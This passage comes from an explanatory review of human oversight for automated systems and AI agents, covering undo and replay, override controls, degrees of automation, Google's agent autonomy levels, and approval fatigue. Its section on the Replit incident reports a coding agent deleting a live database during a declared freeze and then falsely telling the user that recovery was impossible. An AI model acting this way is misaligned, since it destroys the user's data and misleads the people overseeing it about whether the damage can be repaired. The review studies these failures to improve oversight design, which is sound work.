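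Both methods used the virtual model, so the experiment can't show how much a preview helps. Some participants complained about transparency when the planner chose the moves. One disliked that "it appears to work magically", although the virtual arm had shown the moves in advance. People who watch a plan can see what will happen, but they may still not know why the planner chose it.

### Editing an agent's plan

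Language-model agents usually write their plans in ordinary sentences, which makes them easy to show and seemingly easy to edit. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that drafts a plan with the user and starts work only when she presses "Accept" or types "accept". The plan on the screen differs from the agent's internal version, so the software has to translate her edits. If it translates one badly, she will have approved a plan the agent isn't following.

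In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the largest of the recent studies, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. They varied how much people took part in planning and in carrying out the steps. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution. It did not help them judge when to trust the results, possibly because a wrong plan could still sound plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

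An "edit plan" button helps when the plan is flawed and the user can see the flaw. Changes to a plan that was already good won't improve it and may make it worse, so the button is not a safeguard by itself.

One way to limit the damage from an edit is to restrict how much of the plan it can change. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a prototype that draws a plan as a graph, with a box for each task and lines for the data passed between tasks. A user can change a box by hand, and the software applies exactly that change without using the language model. If she comments on the whole plan, the model rewrites all of it. If she selects a few boxes and comments on those, the model rewrites only them. The last option protects the parts she has already checked, but the model receives only the selected boxes and their inputs and outputs, so its rewrite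 may overlook something relevant elsewhere in the plan.

The prototype can run a single box of the plan and show its output before running the rest. Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory tried it. They combined the different kinds of edit and had to weigh effort against control and risk. All used language models daily or constantly, so the results may not hold for people who rarely use them.

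People also edit running agents to find out what is wrong with them. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports eight sessions in which participants changed messages between agents 24 times, to add detail, simplify a task or alter the plan. In one session, the agents were struggling to find the baseball player with the most walks and then give his number of at bats. The participant deleted the second half of the instruction to see whether the agents could manage the first. This is a sensible way to diagnose a fault when the agents are only looking things up, but if they are changing a live database, users need to be able to undo each trial.

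### Rewind, repair and replay

Undoing the manager's action by hand may achieve little. If the operator puts four servers back, the manager removes them again a minute later, because its goal and its limit of 500 connections have not changed. She also has to correct whatever led to the action.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, designed an undo for whole systems that includes this correction. They built it for an e-mail store, a server that receives messages and lets people read them. Suppose an administrator installs a spam filter on Monday, and on Tuesday discovers that it has been throwing away good mail. Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the filter, but would also lose everything that has arrived or changed since. Their design has three steps:

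1. Rewind. The system restores all its stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. Repair. The administrator corrects the filter, or makes any other change she likes.
3. Replay. The system repeats everything that users and outside senders have asked of it since that point, and the repaired software handles each request afresh.

Replay works because a separate program in front of the mail server records each request before the server processes it. The record therefore contains requests such as "deliver this message", not results such as "the filter deleted this message". Replaying the results would delete the good mail a second time.

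The researchers measured the costs on a test system with 10,000 simulated users at peak load:

- The extra recording added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, spread over everything the user did from login to logout.
- The log took up an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of it for all 10,000. (This leaves out the effect of a bug that more than doubled the size of the log.)
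- Rewinding took 590 seconds. It took eight if the administrator gave up the ability to undo the rewind.
- Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic.

Replay time is the most troublesome figure. After ten hours of peak traffic, replay would take more than seven and a half hours. During that time, new mail waits, and users can read their messages but not change them. Brown and Patterson thought they could make replay much faster, since most of the time went to opening and closing connections.

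Effects that have already left the system are harder to undo. If a user has read a message that the corrected filter now removes, the system can't make her forget it, so it puts a note in her mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. If she deleted something because of what she read, her reason may no longer apply, so the system cancels the deletion and tells her.

Rejected mail is harder to handle. A sender who learns that his message failed may telephone instead, so delivering it a day later could cause confusion. The system therefore never delivers a message after reporting a final failure. When a delivery fails, it immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying, and it typically waits four hours before reporting a final failure, which gives the administrator time to find her mistake.

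The web shop's manager could use the same delay. In the earlier example, the chance that a disk was corrupted had to reach 99.2% before the manager could wipe it without asking, because replacing the data would take 600 minutes. If the manager switches to a copy and keeps the old disk untouched for a day, putting the disk back might take ten minutes. It can then make the switch without asking whenever the chance of corruption is above 50%, the same threshold as for moving traffic, and wipe the disk later.

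Brown and Patterson expected undo to reduce operators' stress and let them experiment, but had not yet tested it with operators. Undo could also make people more careless, and Brown and Patterson recognised that its effects on behaviour needed study.

### The Replit deletion

An undo function is little use to someone who believes it won't work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

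When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes his later post that "the rollback did work", while Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually". The accounts agree that he got the data back but differ on how. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes.

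Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The separation matters most, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

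Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim, but users shouldn't have to do that, especially just after losing a database. The agent's answer about recovery was fluent, but the facts were in the backup software. An interface should get them from there and show them next to the agent's text: "Last restore point 14:05. Includes the database. Restoring will discard changes made since then." It should also show when somebody last tested a restore, since a backup may have failed without anyone noticing, as in Oppenheimer's case of the reformatted disk.

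### When a correction becomes a habit

Some systems learn from every correction. The Nest thermostat, on sale from 2011, built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made to the temperature. It produced a first version in about a week and kept adjusting it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households with a Nest, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

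Most of the users liked the thermostat, largely for its design and for the remote control on their phones. They disagreed about how well it learned. Nine found that it remembered their settings well enough, while eight found that the learning worked badly. One man was happy with it in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat added the lower setting to its routine.

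The thermostat couldn't distinguish a visit from a new habit, because either could lead to the same lower settings at certain times on certain days. A long visit produces a very consistent pattern, so more data wouldn't necessarily have helped. Yang and Newman doubted that extra sensors could solve the problem either, since some of what people do is unpredictable or too rare to form a pattern.

Participants who tried to correct the thermostat's learning often couldn't tell what their corrections did. One deleted the temporary settings it had learned. It then stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault. Another turned off the feature that detects an empty house, because it had let his home get too warm while he was working there. He then walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours so that it would detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in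 an empty house, but he left the feature off because he expected it to go wrong again.

Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the system learns from ordinary adjustments but lets people mark the ones it should ignore. They saw that this would be harder to design than to program, because people don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional, and it isn't clear when to ask them afterwards.

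The study's participants were mostly affluent, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men. Many worked in software, so they were probably better able than most people to work out what the thermostat was doing. The study looked at the first version of one product, and the participants were end users with little time to spend on a thermostat. Operators have more reason to study the systems they run, but they can face the same ambiguity.

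### What an override control has to show

Suppose the shop's database now accepts 1,000 connections, and the manager has that figure. At 9 a.m. on Friday, with traffic at 900 requests a second, the operator sets the number of servers to sixteen because a sale starts at noon. A manager that learns from corrections could infer that she wants sixteen servers every Friday, that she wants sixteen whenever traffic reaches 900, or that she likes a lot of spare capacity. All three inferences are wrong, and the setting doesn't record the sale as her reason.

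The control should settle the matter when she uses it:

| | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Scope | You are setting the number of servers. The manager still runs backups and repairs. It will not exceed the database's limit of 1,000 connections |
| Duration | Until 18:00 today. The manager will then choose the number again. At present traffic it would choose 10 |
| Effect on learning | The manager will not learn from this change. [Use it as an example] |

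When an operator takes over one setting, the system has to show which safeguards remain in force. Otherwise, she may assume that it is still protecting her from the consequences of her change, or that it has stopped managing everything else.

An override with no end time can stay in force after the reason for it has passed. Six unneeded servers at $1 an hour each cost the shop $144 a day until somebody notices. But an override that expires without warning is dangerous too, since the sale may still be busy at 18:00. The system should remind the operator shortly before the override ends and let her extend it.

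When a change is set to expire, the safer default is for the manager not to learn from it, because the operator has already indicated that it is temporary. If she wants the manager to learn from it, the screen should show the lesson ("Before a sale: 16 servers") so that she can correct it. The record should also include her name. One Nest owner wondered how the thermostat interpreted adjustments by three different people, and a manager with several operators could average their preferences into one that none of them holds.

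Sometimes the operator will realise only later that the manager has learned the wrong thing, and resetting the number of servers won't undo what it learned. Brown and Patterson's design suggests a remedy: it lets an administrator delete requests from the record before replaying it. If the manager keeps a record of everything it learned from, the operator could remove last Friday's override and have the manager relearn from the rest.

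## Which decisions should stay with people, and how can an interface strengthen their judgement?

With an override, a person temporarily takes one decision back from the manager. Someone also has to settle in advance which decisions the manager should make at all. This choice is rarely all or nothing, because software can take over some parts of a decision and leave the rest to people.

### Four stages of a decision

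*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These closely match the four steps of an autonomic manager's loop. Software can do a little or a lot at each stage, so a system may do all the analysis and leave the choice entirely to a person. The degree of automation rises when software does more within a stage or takes over a later one.

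| Stage | Low automation in the web shop | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator looks up each reading | Software collects the readings and filters out those it rates as irrelevant |
| Analysing it | She compares the readings with the limits | Software reports that the database is the bottleneck |
| Choosing an action | She settles on ten servers | Software settles on ten, and she can at most veto it |
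| Carrying it out | She stops four servers | Software stops them |

IBM had its own scale for companies moving towards autonomic computing. Ganek and Corbi described five levels, which fit the four stages roughly like this:

| IBM's level | What the software does | What the staff do | Stages automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Each component reports its own data | Set up, watch and replace each component | Hardly any |
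| Managed | Tools gather the data on fewer consoles | Analyse it and act | Acquiring |
| Predictive | Finds patterns across components and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions | Acquiring, analysing, part of choosing |
| Adaptive | Acts by itself, guided by service agreements | Manage performance against those agreements | All four |
| Autonomic | Acts by itself, guided by business policies | Monitor the business and change its objectives | All four |

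The last two levels look the same on the four stages because they differ in the kind of goal people supply, and the stages begin only after someone has supplied one. The case for leaving a decision to people is clearest for setting goals, since the manager cannot determine by measurement how many slow pages the shop's owner would accept to save a dollar.

IBM expected companies to move from the predictive level to the adaptive one as the technology improved and people became more comfortable with its advice. But people can be comfortable with advice that is often wrong, so comfort is a poor test of whether to make that move. IBM also listed "reduced dependency on deep skills" as a benefit of the predictive level, but staff at that level still have to approve each action, and without deep skills they will find it hard to recognise a recommendation they should refuse.

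### Better routine work, worse recovery

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, which fall harder the taller they are. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

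For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and ranked the results from lowest to highest, counting results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if a higher degree of automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

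| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first and last rows are benefits, and the middle two are drawbacks. Because the method uses only ranks, it shows how consistent each pattern is but not how large. A tau of −0.34 could mean that people needed two extra seconds to recover, or 20 extra minutes.

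The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though only two of the six measured the latter. People who choose for themselves probably handle failures better because they keep a better grasp of the situation, an explanation proposed by Endsley and Kiris, whose experiment is one of the 18. Another of the 18, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people gained most when software took over the last stage, carrying out the actions, but that they recovered worse from a failure if they had stopped doing this themselves.

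Researchers dispute whether any of this applies to experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference on any of the six measures. They also reported that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that can't be ranked from less to more automated.

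Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computer helped them run test procedures at one of four degrees of automation. With more automation, operators handled a fault no worse and had better situation awareness.

Wickens and colleagues had five objections:

- The fault was a valve that failed to close. The software that helped the operators kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation fails.
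- The measure of awareness covered which readings mattered, and not what their values were.
- The operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, which is half of the trade.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

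The objection about the valve is the most important for self-managing systems. If the shop's database breaks while the manager works properly, more automation may well help the operator. If the manager is wrong because its limit is out of date, she has to notice and take over, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that case. The student experiments cover it, but their participants were not experienced engineers.

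Even where the trade is real, it may be worth making. Suppose that letting the manager choose the number of servers saves the operator five minutes on each of 100 decisions a month. Once a month the manager fails, and she takes 40 minutes longer to recover than she would have with more practice. She saves 500 minutes and loses 40. But if the shop is down during those 40 minutes, and a minute of downtime costs as much as 20 minutes of her time, the loss is equivalent to 800 minutes and she should keep the choice. (These figures are invented.)

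### An answer, a criticism or the evidence

Software can help an operator who keeps the choice in at least three ways. Suppose again that traffic is 900 requests a second and pages are slow:

- It can give an answer: "Reduce to 10 servers."
- It can criticise her own plan. She enters sixteen, and the screen responds, "16 servers would open 800 database connections. Limit on file: 500."
- It can show evidence for and against several options, such as the capacity, connections and cost of ten, fourteen and sixteen servers, without recommending any of them.

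An answer is the quickest kind of help to use, but it can affect how people think about the problem. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) were concerned about brittleness, software's tendency to fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate. They had 30 airline pilots change flight plans to avoid bad weather, using different versions of a planning program. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the program worked out the consequences. In another, they could also set conditions and have the program search for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route without being asked.

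The design strongly influenced how the pilots reasoned and what they chose. In one case the program made a poor proposal because its model did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal automatically were more likely to accept it than those who had started by exploring routes themselves. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers.

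*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) concludes that designers usually keep a person "in the loop" to catch the mistakes of brittle software, but that seeing the software's suggestion early can bias that person's judgement.

A program that criticises the operator's plan avoids this because she forms the plan first. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested this approach in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999) with technologists who identify antibodies in blood samples. The program let them work and warned them when a step looked wrong. Those who used it made fewer wrong identifications than a control group, and did no worse in a case that went beyond the program's knowledge. The approach requires an operator who is able to form a plan and has time to do so. The criticism can also be wrong, as the objection to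 sixteen servers would be if the database now accepted 1,000 connections, but the operator will have her own reasons to compare it with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to get people to think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

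Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence instead of answers. People choose which hypotheses to consider, and the software shows what supports and contradicts each one. Le and colleagues tested a version in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), in which people judged house prices. Those who saw evidence for each possible answer decided more accurately than those who got a recommendation, but they were slightly more likely to reject a right answer. The result is encouraging, although the task involved no time pressure and little expertise.

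Showing several options also has a drawback. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, performance was significantly worse when people and software drew up the options together than when either did it alone. For a reversible action in an emergency, a plain answer is probably best, since the operator can undo a mistake faster than she can weigh the evidence. For an irreversible action, such as wiping a disk, it is worth making her commit to a view first.

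### How Google divides the work

Google has described a real division of work in some detail. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, an undated white paper that was online by June 2026, explain how language-model agents help the company's site reliability engineers. The paper defines five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Raises alerts | Investigate, decide and act |
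| L1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and act |
| L2 | Also proposes an action, and carries it out after approval | Approve or refuse |
| L3 | Also approves its own actions in well-defined cases | Handle new kinds of incident, and often get a notification of what the software did |
| L4 | Manages a whole incident, and changes its approach if the first repair fails | None of the steps in handling the incident |

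At L2, the agent goes beyond analysis and chooses an action before the engineer sees it. Google classes the decision as a human one, but the engineer's role is closer to holding a veto than to making a decision.

Several tools work at L1. One intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes gathering facts, with links to the original data, before the engineer sees it. This tool can't change anything. Another gives her one credible lead on the cause and steps for verifying it. A third builds a dashboard for the incident from more than 100 automatic checks written by different product teams.

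An agent called AI Operator can also act. It works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations, in roughly these steps:

1. It investigates an alert along several lines at once, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. The engineer can read its chain of reasoning, comment on any step or direct it elsewhere. (That text may not be a faithful record of why the model acts.)
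2. It picks a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines.
3. A separate control program, Actus, turns the remedy into a definite plan. It performs a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action.
4. If the agent has asked to act alone but the risk looks high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to a person. Moving traffic may be safe on an ordinary afternoon and dangerous at a regional peak.
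5. After acting, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again.
6. If it can't find the cause, or the incident is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation to the incident page.

A "Red Button" also lets engineers pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. A pause can leave a change half made, so the screen should also show what each paused action has already done.

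The best feature of this design is that Actus is separate from the agent and follows fixed rules, so its checks work whether or not the agent's reasoning is sound. Returning to human approval also sends engineers the actions most worth checking, provided the risk scores are good.

The hand-over record addresses one of Bainbridge's worries, that an operator called to an emergency has no time to understand it. But the record comes from an agent that has just failed to solve the problem, and its leading theory could mislead the engineer much as the poor route misled Layton's pilots. Showing her the measurements and the actions already taken before the agent's theories would be safer.

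Google claims that the suggested leads cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, based on controlled comparisons between incidents with and without them. It credits the investigation dashboards with a cut of roughly 44% in the incidents they support. Both figures are Google's own, and they measure speed rather than the quality of people's judgement. An average improvement can also hide incidents that the lead made longer. Suppose incidents normally take 60 minutes. If the lead is right in 80% of them and saves 12 minutes each time, but is wrong in the other 20% and wastes 18, the average still falls by six minutes, or 10%.

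Redick (2026), a practitioner, says in *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops* that he has seen outage minutes lost to chasing false positives "countless times", though his talk's abstract gives no data.

### Does approval check anything?

At L2, safety depends partly on engineers refusing bad proposals. Google's paper warns that as agents write four to ten times as much code, reviewing it line by line will lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping. Requests for approval could easily have the same effect.

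Some of the best public data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software with a language model. By default, it asks permission before many of its actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. That rate suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, ten of them wrong, and two engineers each refuse 14. Both have a 93% approval rate, even if one reads every request carefully and the other refuses at random.

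| | Careful engineer | Random engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong requests refused | 10 | 0.7 on average |
| Right requests refused | 4 | 13.3 on average |

A company that wants to know whether an engineer is reviewing requests attentively must look at which ones they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images, and a company could similarly insert harmless fake requests that any attentive engineer would reject. These tests may also help engineers stay alert by giving them something to find.

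People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more interruptions. Anthropic sells the tool, and the data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

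Many people who build self-managing systems would welcome that change. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) drew on a survey of 113 practitioners and concluded that people should supervise such systems without taking part in every decision, because that would make them a bottleneck. But irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk, still need approval beforehand, because interrupting the agent afterwards can't undo them.

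Fewer permission requests should make each one easier to take seriously. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, where it could reach only certain files and network addresses, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The limits make many of the agent's actions harmless enough to need no approval. Google applies the same principle by requiring that no tool be able to bring down production by itself.

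Careless approval can also distort the evidence for giving an agent more freedom. Google promotes agents from L2 to L3 after they do well against "Golden" data, which are expert-verified records of the right response. Google collects these records when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The software suggests what she did to resolve it, and she accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion. This saves her a tedious job, but she may be tired and eager to finish. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, the mistake becomes part of the standard by which Google judges its agents.

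### Skills that people stop using

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that don't scale. They want engineers to instead design safety limits, curate evaluation data and govern the agents. They have a point, because no amount of practice would let a person respond to thousands of incidents by hand. Some skills, such as remembering the exact syntax of a command, may not be worth keeping.

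Other skills are harder to give up. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

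These doctors were experienced, and the drop came within a few months. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that experts will keep their skills when software does the looking for them.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This is a problem for Google's plan, because engineers who govern agents will depend on this kind of skill. For example, they need to understand what happens when traffic moves to set a sensible limit on moving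 it.

New engineers may never acquire the understanding that their older colleagues are losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The FAA's design standard *Automation* (2003) calls for users to have an active role because they may lose their skills if they are less involved.

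A team can automate most of its work and still keep some for people. Suppose agents handle 1,000 minor incidents a year, and the team reserves a random 5% for people to diagnose before they see the agent's answer. With ten engineers, each gets five incidents a year. If each incident takes 30 minutes longer, the team spends an extra 25 hours a year. The engineers get practice on real incidents, and the team gets human diagnoses that the agent's suggestions haven't influenced, which would make much better Golden data. Five incidents a year may not be enough to maintain anyone's skill, so the team would have to test that and adjust the share.

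### What the EU AI Act asks for

European law will require some of this for certain systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act states that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, and that its interface must make this possible. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

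- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or something similar.

The article doesn't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

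Most autonomic managers will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and its introductory text gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software that picks the number of servers for a web shop is very different from such a system.

Article 14 asks for many of the right things, but some are easier to write into a manual than to achieve. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so telling operators about it won't be enough. A designer who takes the requirement seriously would have to change what operators see and when, and measure how often they catch a wrong output.

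When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the Act generally forbids acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the second check may be worth very little if the second person can see that the first has already approved the match.
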